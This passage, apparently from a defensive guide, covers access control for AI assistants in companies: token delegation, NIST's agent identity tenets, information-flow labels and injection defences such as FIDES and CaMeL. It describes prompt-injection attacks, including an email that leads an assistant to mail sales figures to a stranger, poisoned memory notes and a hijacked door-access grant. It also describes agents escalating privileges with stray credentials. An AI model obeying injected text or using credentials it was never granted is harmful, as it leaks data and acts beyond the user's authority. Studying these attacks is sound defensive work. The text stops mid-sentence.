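An audience check doesn't stop a thief from using a token at the service it was issued for. Most tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who holds them. API keys, the long strings that many services accept from programs in place of a login, work the same way. NIST points out that neither proves who is calling, and that developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

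According to the same post, the loss and misuse of long-lived tokens have caused many serious security incidents. The token theft at Drift, a sales chat product owned by Salesloft, brought the risk to wide attention in August 2025.

An agent that searches files can also find credentials in them. Suppose one of the 950 documents a salesperson may read is an old setup guide in which an administrator pasted an API key for the payroll system. The salesperson may never open the guide, or may not know what to do with the key. But an assistant looking for bonus figures might well try the key if it has a tool that can reach the payroll system. The assistant's effective permission then includes payroll, even though no administrator granted it. The post warns that agents with strictly limited authorization may still find "orphaned credentials" and use them to gain further privileges.

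The most basic defense against leaked credentials is to give them a short lifetime. If an API key leaks in a log and stays valid for a year, someone who finds it six months later can still use it, whereas a token that expires after five minutes would be useless by then.

Companies can also tie a token to its rightful holder. Under a standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, the assistant uses a private key to sign a small proof for each request, and the index checks that the proof matches the key the token is bound to. This mostly prevents misuse of tokens that leak through logs and files, because a thief who copies only the token can't produce the proof. It doesn't stop a thief who controls the assistant's server and can produce proofs from there.

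On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens (Internal Report 8587), written jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidelines aren't specific to AI, which seems right because a stolen token works the same way whether or not the program it was taken from contained a language model.

### NIST's ten tenets

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs a larger project on the identity of agents. The project began in February 2026 with a concept paper in which Booth and colleagues mostly asked questions, such as how an agent should prove that it has authority for a particular action. They also asked how a company can limit an agent to the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Other questions were how sensitive data becomes when an agent combines it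 from several sources, and whether the user may see the result.

Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that around 650 responses came in by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Galluzzo told a conference audience that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when NIST starts this kind of work.

Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published ten tenets on 27 October with colleagues at NIST and the research organisation MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes what they require together. The sales assistant, as the company first built it, does badly:

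| What the tenets require | The sales assistant |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it | One service account for everyone, with no link to the salesperson |
| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | All 1,000 documents, all the time; revoking access stops the assistant for every user |
| People become involved when the stakes rise | Mail goes to strangers without anyone's approval |
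| What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | The model's tool calls run with whatever rights the service account has |
| A tamper-evident record of actions exists that the agent cannot alter | A log that shows the service account and nobody else |

According to Biometric Update, the tenets depend on each other, and stopping a confused deputy takes several at once. With the salesperson's bonus question, for example, delegation brings her identity to the index, but the index must still make a definite decision, outside the model, about each document.

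NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Responses to its request for information about securing AI agents agree. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus among them that NIST's existing Digital Identity Guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, described a mismatch between the fine-grained results that people and agents expect from identity systems and what companies have put in place.

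Respondents to the concept paper disagreed about whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones. Galluzzo says more of them prefer extensions. That preference seems right for a company assistant, because token exchange has been available since 2020 and is enough to keep salespeople out of the 50 pay files. The case for new standards is stronger when the agent belongs to a consumer, since a shop has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. If the customer has shared a password with the agent, the shop may not be able to tell the two apart.

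Under the concept paper, the project would at first exclude agents from untrusted outside sources and focus on use inside companies. NIST has since decided to look at consumer uses as well. The paper also excluded systems that only retrieve documents to help a model answer, because the project is about agents that act. That exclusion doesn't mean simple retrieval is safe, since a search-only assistant could leak the pay files just as easily.

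The tenets are design goals, and NIST has not yet demonstrated a system that meets them. It plans to build examples from commercial products in its laboratories and publish the details in a practice guide. Until then, the tenets are most useful as a list of questions to ask about a design.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order directs US agencies to use "super intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. NCCoE's project page is now called *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, but the concept paper it links to still has "AI" in its title. The new term doesn't indicate how capable the agents are.

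### What correct identity leaves open

None of this stops the stranger's email. If the model follows the email's instructions while summarizing the salesperson's mail, it searches for the sales figures with a valid token, and she is allowed both to read those figures and to send mail outside the company.

Every identity check returns the correct result. Delegation protects the 50 pay files, but the stranger, who has no rights, can still reach the other 950 documents through her. The assistant is again a confused deputy, this time misusing her privileges.

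Identity checks establish whose authority a request carries, but not whether that person wanted the request made. Biometric Update reports that Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, said at the same conference that an agent can show that it authenticated with a valid passkey even though nobody has verified the specific intent behind its request.

Narrower delegation reduces the damage. Vuppala recommends delegating "a task, not a role", which means one named action on one named resource, with an expiry. Summarising the day's mail requires access only to the inbox, so if the assistant's token covered nothing else, the search for sales figures would fail. This works well for predictable tasks. But much of an assistant's appeal is that it can work out what a task requires. Booth and colleagues' question about least privilege for unpredictable actions has no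 good general answer yet.

Another option is to ask the user to confirm the request. In Vuppala's design, the assistant shows the user exactly what it is about to submit, and her confirmation is valid once, for that request only. If the assistant changes the target or the level of access, it needs a new confirmation. The agent must also be unable to produce the confirmation itself, because if it could click its own "approve" button, the record would be worthless. For riskier requests, Vuppala suggests a passkey tap or a biometric check.

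He also describes a three-run test for this that any company could copy. In the first run, the request goes through the proper approver, and the user should gain access. In the second, the same signed-in user presses the agent to grant access directly, and the application should refuse. In the third, the connection fails after the system has saved the request, and a retry should not create a duplicate request. The sign-in is valid in all three runs, but only the approver's decision should change what the user can see.

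People stop reading approval requests if they get too many. Suppose the sales assistant makes 40 tool calls a day for each salesperson and requests approval for every one. Each salesperson then gets 200 prompts in a working week, nearly all of them harmless, and by Friday will be clicking "allow" without reading them. NIST compares this *consent fatigue* with an established attack on phone-based logins, in which a thief who has someone's password triggers login prompts repeatedly until the victim approves one to make them stop. An agent that asks too often can create the same habit without any attacker, and the company's record of human approvals is then weak evidence that anyone reviewed the requests.

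The prompts can also become a way to steal credentials. MCP's *elicitation* feature lets a server ask the user for more input partway through a task. This helps when a request is ambiguous, but an attacker could use it to ask for a password. The MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, so users have reason to be suspicious of any password request from an assistant.

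The company can have the assistant ask less often and at better-chosen moments. If it asked only before mailing an address that the salesperson had never written to, she might get five prompts a week instead of 200, and one of them would be for the stranger's address. Some AI providers are also working on what NIST calls "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of planned actions at the start. A plan to read and summarize the inbox includes no outgoing mail, so a program that enforced it would block the message to the stranger. A vaguer plan, such as "deal with my mail", would probably let the message through.

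The content of an approval prompt matters as much as the number of prompts. If the prompt shows the salesperson only a recipient and a subject line, she can read every word of it and still unknowingly approve a message with the sales figures attached.

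## Data boundaries: the sensitivity and origin of what the model reads

Since the stranger's email gets past every identity check, the company needs rules about the data itself. The sales figures are too sensitive to send to an outside address, and the request to send them came from someone with no authority over the assistant.

A data boundary is a trust boundary where data of a different sensitivity or origin enters. An AI assistant's context constantly crosses such boundaries because the surrounding program keeps adding emails and documents to the same text.

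### Why one label is not enough

A *confidentiality label* marks how widely the company may disclose data, here Public, Internal or Confidential. An *integrity label* marks whether data comes from a source that is allowed to influence actions, here Trusted or Untrusted. The integrity label doesn't measure accuracy, so a Trusted price list may contain a typing error and an Untrusted email may be accurate.

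The two labels vary independently:

| | Trusted | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | The company's published price list | A stranger's email |
| **Confidential** | A signed contract from the company's archive | A customer's email that contains their bank details |

If the company graded only sensitivity, as many do, the stranger's email would get the lowest grade and the least attention. The assistant could mail the contract to anyone if the company graded only integrity, because the contract comes from a trusted source.

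### The rules for combining data

In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE wrote rules for keeping data secret. Let C(x) be the confidentiality level of x, with Public < Internal < Confidential. A program *p* may read a file *f* only if C(f) ≤ C(p), and may write to it only if C(p) ≤ C(f). The write rule stops a program that has read Confidential data from copying it into a Public file.

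A few years later Kenneth Biba reversed both rules to protect integrity. Let I(x) be the integrity level of x, with Untrusted < Trusted. A program p may read a file f only if I(p) ≤ I(f), and may write to it only if I(f) ≤ I(p). A Trusted program therefore cannot read Untrusted files, which could corrupt it.

Biba's reading rule, taken literally, would forbid a Trusted assistant from opening mail from outside. Biba also described a looser version, in which a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the lowest-integrity data it has read. This suits an assistant better because it can read the stranger's email, though afterwards it is no longer allowed to act as a Trusted program.

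Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* gave such rules a common form. She wrote *a* ⊑ *b* when data with label *a* may flow to a place with label *b*. For confidentiality, Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Confidential. For integrity, Trusted ⊑ Untrusted, because treating good data with suspicion is safe and the reverse isn't. Anything computed from two inputs gets their *join*, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that both inputs may flow to. For a pair of labels:

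(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (higher of c₁ and c₂, lower of i₁ and i₂)

In words, combined data takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity of its parts.

### One context, worked through

Suppose a customer called Northgate emails to ask for a lower price, and the salesperson asks the assistant what the contract allows. The context fills up as follows:

| Added to the context | Its own label | Label of the whole context |
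|---|---|---|
| The salesperson's request | Internal, Trusted | Internal, Trusted |
| The contract | Confidential, Trusted | Confidential, Trusted |
| Northgate's email | Public, Untrusted | Confidential, Untrusted |

None of the three items is both Confidential and Untrusted, so a reviewer who looked at them one by one would miss the combination. The order in which they arrive does not affect the result.

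The model can draw on anything in its context, so its output gets the label of the whole context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two policies that a program can check before each tool call. A consequential action, such as changing a customer's bank details, requires a Trusted label. Data may go out through a channel only if everyone who receives it is allowed to read it. The assistant in this example fails both tests, so it may not email the context's contents outside the company or take consequential actions.

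It can still answer the salesperson, who is allowed to read all three items. Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as harmless by default, but the EchoLeak attack leaked data through an image in one. The company therefore also has to check any reply that can load outside content.

Each policy is useful without the other. The confidentiality policy limits what an attacker can learn, though it doesn't stop an injected instruction from influencing the assistant. Under the integrity policy, only a Trusted context can release a secret, so one can usually assume the user meant to release it.

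Three levels of confidentiality are rather coarse. The Confidential label stops the assistant from sending Northgate even its own contract. Costa and colleagues also allow a label that lists the permitted readers, and the join then keeps only the readers that all the inputs share. Suppose the salesperson, her manager and Northgate may read the contract, but only the salesperson and her manager may read a note about discounts. The assistant can send Northgate a message based on the contract alone, but if the note was also in the context, it can send the message only to the manager.

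### Filtering what the search returns

The index can check the salesperson's permissions before it searches or afterwards, and each has a weakness.

Suppose she asks about bonuses, and eight of the ten closest passages are from pay files. If the index filters after the search, it discards those eight and her answer is based on only two passages. If it filters first, it searches only the 950 documents she may read and finds ten usable passages. Filtering afterwards can also leak information, because she can infer from a message like "eight results hidden" that there are pay documents about that subject.

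Filtering before the search requires a copy of the permissions in the index, and that copy can go out of date. If the company refreshes it every night and the salesperson changes teams at nine in the morning, she can still retrieve her old team's contracts for the rest of the day. It is sensible to filter with the copy first, then check the ten passages found against the current permissions in the system that holds the documents. Ten live checks add little work, and if a check can't be completed, the index can withhold the passage.

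Microsoft 365 Copilot works with the signed-in user's rights, as Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2024) notes. If a sensitivity label encrypts a document, Microsoft requires the user to have the EXTRACT right as well as the right to view the document before Copilot may summarize it. A company can therefore let staff read a document without letting Copilot process it.

A permission filter controls which passages enter the model's context, but it has no effect on what happens to them afterwards. For example, only a label that stays attached to sales figures can keep them out of an email to a stranger.

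### The Copilot labelling fault

Labels also fail when the component that should read them has a bug. On 21 January 2026 Microsoft identified a fault, CW1226324, in which Copilot Chat was summarizing emails labeled "confidential", even though customers had set up data loss prevention policies that should have kept it from using them. Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to an advisory quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026). It began rolling out a fix in early February.

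The Copilot bug seems not to have leaked emails between colleagues, though the headlines made it sound that way. *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's statement to ITPro that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see, and that the affected messages were ones the user had written. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) cites a BBC report that a notice about the fault had appeared on an NHS England support dashboard. The NHS said that drafts and sent mail stayed accessible only to their authors and that no patient data had leaked.

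The data boundary failed, but the identity boundary held. This is less serious than a colleague reading the mail, but it still matters because material the customer had deliberately kept from the model was now in the same context as whatever else Copilot had retrieved. The inbox was apparently unaffected, so a test that used only the inbox would have passed. That is a good reason to test every folder and file type an assistant can reach.

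Customers can create the same gap themselves. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" while no Copilot rule covers that label. After a company adds a rule, Bertram writes, information can still get out through citations, document titles and files that users upload into a prompt.

### Embeddings, summaries and memories

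An assistant produces new data from old data all day, and each product needs the label of its sources.

*Embeddings*, the lists of numbers that the index uses to compare meanings, can reveal much of the original text. The embedding of a pay file therefore needs the same protection as the file, and the company should delete both together.

The need is more obvious with summaries, since a summary of a pay file is about pay. Microsoft applies part of the combination rule, so if Copilot drafts a proposal from a Highly Confidential analysis and a Confidential brief, the proposal inherits the Highly Confidential label. An inherited label can replace a weaker one that someone set by hand, but not a stronger one.

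Giving an output the highest sensitivity label among its sources is a good default, but it isn't quite enough. Suppose the Northgate contract and another customer's contract are both Confidential, but different teams may read them. A summary of the two is also Confidential, and only people on both teams should see it. A label without a list of readers doesn't record that restriction. Sensitivity labels also don't record integrity, meaning how far the content can be trusted, so a summary of a stranger's email can look like an ordinary internal document.

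Lost integrity labels do the most damage in an assistant's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes an attack that starts with text an attacker puts on a web page. The assistant reads the page and saves a summary as its own note. Weeks later, an unrelated question retrieves the note, and the assistant acts on it. A digital signature on the note doesn't help, because the assistant did write it.

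The MemLineage defence signs each note and records which earlier notes and outside sources influenced it. Each link has a weight for the strength of the influence. If every link on a path from an outside source to the note has a weight above a threshold, the note inherits the Untrusted label. A gate then blocks any sensitive action that relies on the note, though the assistant can still use the note to answer questions.

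The threshold is the weak point. Ouyang and Hou give an example where the first link weighs 0.9 and each further link weighs 0.7 times the one before. The fifth link then weighs about 0.22 (0.9 × 0.7⁴), so a threshold of 0.30 would let the note pass as trustworthy. They recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 if notes can be five steps away from their source. A lower threshold catches longer chains but also marks more harmless notes as Untrusted.

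Ouyang and Hou tested three kinds of memory attack with a scripted attacker and no live model. All three succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped one, and MemLineage stopped all three. They also tested a live model on six banking cases from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks and attacks, where only one attack succeeded even without a defence. After they deliberately made the setup more vulnerable, all six attacks succeeded without MemLineage and none succeeded with it.

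Six cases is a small sample, and the scripted attacker didn't adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew how the system estimates influence might try to phrase a text so that it gets a low weight. But the principle that notes must inherit labels doesn't depend on these results. A company can apply it more crudely by giving each new note the label of the whole context it came from.

### FIDES: keeping untrusted text away from the planner

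Under the combination rule, reading a single outside email makes the assistant's context Untrusted, and the assistant can no longer do anything important. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this problem by not showing the email to the model that makes the decisions.

Suppose the salesperson asks for a summary of her three latest emails and wants it sent to her manager.

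1. The main model asks for the emails. They are Untrusted and the context is still Trusted, so the surrounding program stores their text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks a second model to summarize the variable. The second model reads the emails but has no tools, and its summary goes into another variable.
3. The main model writes a call to the mail tool with the manager's address and the name of the second variable.
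4. The program checks the policies, replaces the name with the summary and sends the message.

An instruction hidden in an email can't change the tool or the recipient, because the main model chose both without reading the emails. It can still spoil the summary, and Costa and colleagues mention an injection that produces an empty one. A stricter policy could also require the message text to be Trusted, but then the assistant couldn't send summaries of outside mail.

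Some tasks depend on what an email contains. If the salesperson wants a calendar entry only when someone has asked for a meeting, the main model has to check whether anyone did. FIDES lets the second model answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and attaches that format to the label. The company can then allow a calendar entry after an Untrusted yes or no but refuse one after an Untrusted paragraph.

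Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, because its main model could still open variables and read them. With the checks on, no injection succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo's scoring counted three against FIDES, but the researchers rejected them after reviewing them by hand. Their reasons included that the policy had blocked the calls, or that the attack had altered a text without changing what the agent did, though this can still hurt a reader who relies on the text.

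The cost shows up in the tasks completed when nobody was attacking (in per cent):

| Agent, with GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The averages over the four environments are about 84% for the ordinary agent without checks, 42% for the same agent with checks and 50% for FIDES. Costa and colleagues call the loss of utility "modest", which seems an understatement given these figures. Some of the loss was deliberate, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

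Both models are now old, and current ones would probably handle the variables much better. The security result should still hold for newer models because the checks run outside the model.

FIDES tracks data as it moves from one place to another, so its guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent writes to one supplier when a contract is worth more than a million and to another when it isn't, each supplier learns something about the contract even though neither message quotes it. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this because doing so would bar the agent from nearly any visible action after it reads a secret.

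### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, sets the steps before it reads any outside text. One model writes a short program from the user's request alone, and an interpreter runs it and tracks where each value came from. When the program needs something from an email, a second model, which has no tools, extracts it. Suppose the salesperson asks the assistant to send Northgate's order number to the warehouse. A malicious email could supply a wrong number, but it couldn't add a step that emails the sales figures to a stranger.

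*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) traces this arrangement to Simon Willison's "dual-LLM pattern", which gives tools only to a model that never sees untrusted data. Its own system, ELBA, is more permissive. The model that reads untrusted data may also call tools, but after reading the data it can make only the calls that its labels still permit.

In a comparison on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, both CaMeL and ELBA resisted all 105 attacks with every model tested, even with policy enforcement switched off. This is evidence for separating the models, but it provides little evidence about what the label checks add. The result may also mean that these attacks have become too easy.

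CaMeL has done worse on harder tests. Zhang and Lu (2026) report in *ATrust* that it completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 60 longer tasks in shopping, daily life and software work. Many of these tasks depend on harmless instructions that the agent comes across as it works, such as a website's request for a verification code. CaMeL writes its program before the agent has seen the website, so the program can't include a step for that request. Zhang and Lu are promoting a rival method, so an independent test would be useful, but CaMeL would be expected to do badly on such tasks.

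The ATrust method starts by trusting only the user's request. Whenever a tool returns a result, a small model splits it into pieces and marks each as related or unrelated to the task so far. The related pieces join the trusted material and help the small model judge the next result. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, ATrust reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.80% to 4.37% and raised task completion by 10.00%.

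That is a far better compromise for an assistant that has to follow outside instructions, but it gives up the guarantee. The model that judges whether a piece of text belongs to the task has just read that text, and an attacker can write an instruction that looks relevant. If the salesperson asks for a reply to Northgate about prices, "attach your latest sales figures for comparison" might well seem part of the task. Attacks still succeeded in 4.37% of the 560 cases, or about 24.

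For the sales assistant, ATrust would be a reasonable way to decide what the model reads, but a poor replacement for a fixed rule about what it may send. The company could use ATrust alongside a rule that lets the assistant answer outside requests only with Public data. The assistant could then send the current price list to a customer who emails for it, but couldn't send the sales figures to a stranger.

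### Sending less to each tool

FIDES and CaMeL mostly either allow a tool call or block it, but sometimes it is better to send the call with less data. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The assistant sends the weather service the hospital's name and full address. The service needed only the city, and the extra detail lets its operator guess that she has cancer.

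Li and Xu gave 20 everyday tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained sensitive data that the tool didn't need. When the instructions asked the models to leave such data out, 36% to 76% of the calls still contained it. No attack was involved, and the data crossed the boundary because of the models' helpfulness. These models are a couple of years old, and newer ones may share less.

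ToolMinimize is a program that sits between the assistant and its tools and rewrites each call. It can delete a field, make a value less specific, substitute a placeholder or shorten a number. To measure the effect, Li and Xu add up a privacy cost over every sensitive item in the call:

cost = sum of (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data protection agreement. Necessity is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. In the weather example, the hospital's name scores 4 and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total cost of 10. After the program replaces them with "New York, NY", the cost is 0.

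Rewriting the arguments of 307 live tool calls reduced Li and Xu's penalty score by between 81.2% and 92.0%, and they judged all the rewritten arguments still valid for their tasks. Because they designed the score themselves, the percentages are better for comparing methods than for estimating harm. In one test, the default rules recognized only about 43% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers. An optional language-analysis component raised that to 74%.

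ToolMinimize would help the sales assistant most with its smaller tools. For example, it could change a calendar event's title from "Northgate renewal, 20% discount approved" to "Customer meeting" before the calendar service receives it. It helps less with mail, where it flags fields for review instead of rewriting them. Li and Xu leave prompt injection out of its scope. Because ToolMinimize rewrites only what it recognizes, it works best alongside labels.

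### Missing and wrong labels

Most companies have years of unlabelled documents. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* recommends applying default or automatic labels before Copilot gets access. This helps but leaves gaps. For example, Microsoft notes that content from SharePoint pages and lists doesn't display the label of the site that contains it.

The company can fill in many labels from information it already has. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, and suggest relying on the sender's address when the mail server has authenticated it. The company can likewise take a document's permitted readers from its access list. Any error in these sources carries over to the label. If someone has mistakenly shared a pay file with the whole company, its label will list the whole company as permitted readers.

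Origin is usually easier to establish than sensitivity, because the surrounding program can track which tool produced each piece of text. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a simple rule based on origin, which lets administrators stop Copilot from basing its answers on external or untrusted mail. The option is in preview and off by default.

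It would have kept the stranger's email, and every customer's, away from the assistant. It might also miss the stranger's email if a colleague forwards it, since the forwarded copy has an internal sender. The same problem arises when a salesperson pastes the email into her request, because FIDES treats whatever the user types as Trusted.

Labels are still useful. A company that treats everything from outside as Untrusted, and anything without a label as Internal, blocks the stranger's request without labelling any old documents by hand. It can then concentrate on the collections where a mistake would do serious harm, such as pay and contracts.

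### When labels only ever rise

Under the combination rule, reading a new item can raise the confidentiality of an assistant's context or lower its integrity, but never the reverse. If one in 20 of the items an assistant reads comes from outside, the chance that its context is still Trusted after 30 items is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. By the afternoon, most of the salespeople's assistants would refuse to do anything.

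The easiest remedy is to start a new context for each task, so that data read for one task doesn't restrict the next. Hiding text in variables, as FIDES does, also helps. Costa and colleagues describe an earlier method by Siddiqui and others that finds which inputs influenced a result, then runs the model again with only those. The new answer can safely have the smaller label because the model never saw the other inputs, but the second run takes extra computation.

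*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs flow into a tool call and drops the labels of the others. It removed significantly more *label creep*, its term for unnecessary labels, than six of the seven methods it was compared with. Under an integrity policy like that of FIDES, none of 34 attack calls got through. That is encouraging, but a method that missed one attack in 20 would still have about a one-in-six chance of catching all 34. An estimate is good enough for deciding whether to ask the salesperson a question, but it is a less reliable basis for allowing a payment.

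### Declassification

Some confidential data has to be shared. The salesperson may want to tell Northgate how much it bought last year, although the figure comes from a Confidential report. Deliberately lowering a confidentiality label is called *declassification*, and raising an integrity label is called *endorsement*. Both are exceptions to the combination rule, so the decision has to come from someone or something that the untrusted data can't influence.

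The model that wrote the message is a bad choice for this, because if the stranger's email got the model to send the figures, it can probably also get the model to label them harmless. Endorsing a document because a prompt injection detector found nothing has a similar flaw, and Costa and colleagues warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

A fixed rule is safer where the company can write one, for example that a customer may always receive its own order totals. The yes-or-no answers in FIDES are a rule of this sort, on the assumption that one bit can't carry much of an attack. That is often true, but a job applicant who hides a line in a CV may need only a "yes" on whether to invite them for interview.

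An assistant that reveals only one bit per answer can still give away a four-digit PIN in 14 answers. The join of two yes-or-no labels is also a yes-or-no label, so the label stays the same however many answers the assistant gives. The company would need a separate limit on the number of questions.

In unusual cases, the salesperson herself can approve the release of one figure to one recipient, while the report it came from stays Confidential. The approval prompt should show her the message, any attachment, and a notice that the figure comes from a Confidential report and that an outside email was in the context when the assistant wrote the draft.

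## Privilege boundaries: what the system is able to do

An approval prompt protects the sales figures only if the assistant cannot send them without approval. In July 2026, GitHub, where many companies keep their program code, previewed a feature that lets an AI agent suggest changes to an issue, which is a post that reports a problem or asks for work. The less certain changes wait for a person's approval. GitHub (2026) calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can skip the suggestion and make the change directly.

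A privilege boundary is a trust boundary where a request gains the power to reveal or change something. In an AI assistant, it lies between the model and the program that runs the model's tool calls. A tool call is only text until that program runs it with a credential. The program should therefore check each call just before running it, when the tool, recipient and other details are final.

An instruction in the prompt, such as "never change customer records", can't replace this check, but it helps the model waste less time on calls the program would refuse.

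### Standing authority and capabilities

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial set out the principle of *least privilege*, which is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job needs. The principle limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. If the assistant can't delete records, no misread request, software bug or hostile email can make it delete one.

How much privilege this allows depends on what counts as the job. Over a year, the sales assistant needs to read and send a great deal of mail, but to summarise this morning's unread mail, it needs to read perhaps 30 messages. A program that always holds all the rights it needs over the year has *standing authority*. The alternative is to give the program a capability, Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler, for one task and remove it afterwards.

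Suppose the salesperson's mailbox holds 20,000 messages. A mail tool with standing authority opens any message the model requests. With capabilities, the surrounding program gives the model 30 references, one for each unread message, and the tool accepts nothing else. A hostile email can still contain an instruction to look up last year's contract negotiations, but the model has no reference to those messages. If the model makes up a reference, the tool rejects it because the program keeps its own list of valid ones.

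Company sign-in systems have long made a similar distinction. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes how it works in Kerberos, which is widely used. When Alice logs in, her computer gets a general ticket, which it can use to get a service ticket for any machine she has access to. Anyone who takes over her computer can do the same. A service ticket is valid for only one machine, and that machine can't use it to impersonate Alice elsewhere.

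Dunagan and colleagues found administrators using general tickets for jobs that didn't need them. Some automated scripts logged in to every machine with one powerful account, so an attacker who controlled any of those machines could take over all the others. Changing one such script to use only service tickets took fewer than 20 lines of new code. A script that does the same thing every night is easier to restrict than an AI assistant, whose next task could be almost anything.

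### The intersection rule

The program should run a tool call only if three sets of permissions all include it: what the user may do (U); the agent's ceiling (A), which is the most the company lets the agent do for anyone; and the task's grant (T), which covers what this particular request needs.

allowed actions = U ∩ A ∩ T

The symbol ∩ means "the part they have in common". Suppose the salesperson asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail:

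| Action | User's rights | Agent's ceiling | Task's grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Send mail | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Read customer records | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Change customer records | Yes | No | No | Refuse |

If the stranger's email is among the unread messages, the model may still write calls to look up the figures and mail them out. The program refuses both calls because the task's grant covers only reading mail. Delegation alone couldn't stop them, since she is allowed to do both herself.

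"Send Northgate its order total" requires reading records and sending mail, and the assistant may do both. "Correct Northgate's phone number" requires changing records, which the ceiling doesn't allow, so the salesperson has to make that change herself. If a new colleague who can't open customer records asks for Northgate's order total, the assistant may send mail but can't look up the total.

Each set prevents a failure that the others allow. Without the user's rights, a salesperson could open the pay files. Without the ceiling, the assistant could delete a record for anyone who has the right to delete it, even if the company wants only people to delete records. Without the task's grant, a stranger could take advantage of anything that both the salesperson and the assistant are able to do. The rule also limits the effect of mistakes, because a permission wrongly added to one set does no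 harm as long as another set leaves it out.

A grant to "send mail" is too broad in practice. If Northgate's record contains a hostile note, the assistant could send the order total to the wrong person without exceeding that permission. The grant should also specify the object, as in "send one message to Northgate's registered contact".

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem in CaMeL, the design that fixes its steps before reading any outside text. A homeowner asks the system to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker has added text containing a different ID to that message, and the system gives the attacker access. CaMeL takes exactly the steps the owner requested, but with the wrong ID. No grant could have listed the right ID in advance, because only the message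 contained it. In such cases, the program should show the owner the name attached to the ID before giving access.

A tool that fetches any web address the model writes can also send data out in the address, much as EchoLeak did. The company should list that tool under sending as well as reading.

### Who writes the task's grant

The grant has to come from a source that the stranger's email can't influence. For common tasks, it can be a fixed list, so that clicking a "summarise" button always grants access only to unread mail. For free-form requests, a model can propose a grant from the salesperson's words alone, before the program fetches any mail. That model may misjudge what the task needs, but the stranger's email can't affect its proposal.

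Privilege limits set in advance will be wrong fairly often. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) notes that agents have to take in untrusted input and make decisions as they go, so nobody can list all their actions beforehand. Ji and colleagues define *privilege escalation* as any agent action outside the minimal set that the user's request needs, but acknowledge that this set is "oracle-defined" and often unknown beforehand. The definition is useful for judging an attack afterwards, but a program can't enforce it while the minimal set is unknown.

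When it is unclear which permissions to grant, it is better to be strict about sending, changing and deleting, and more relaxed about reading Public data. If a summary needs one customer's record, the program can ask the salesperson to add that record for this task only. That permission should expire when the task ends, or such additions will gradually accumulate into standing authority.

### Permission as a path

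The three sets describe what the company means to allow, but credentials left within the assistant's reach can add to them. To find these additions, a reviewer can draw a graph with a point for each identity, such as a person's account, a service account or a group. An arrow goes from x to y if x can obtain the means to act as y. If D(y) is everything y may do directly, the effective permission of x is:

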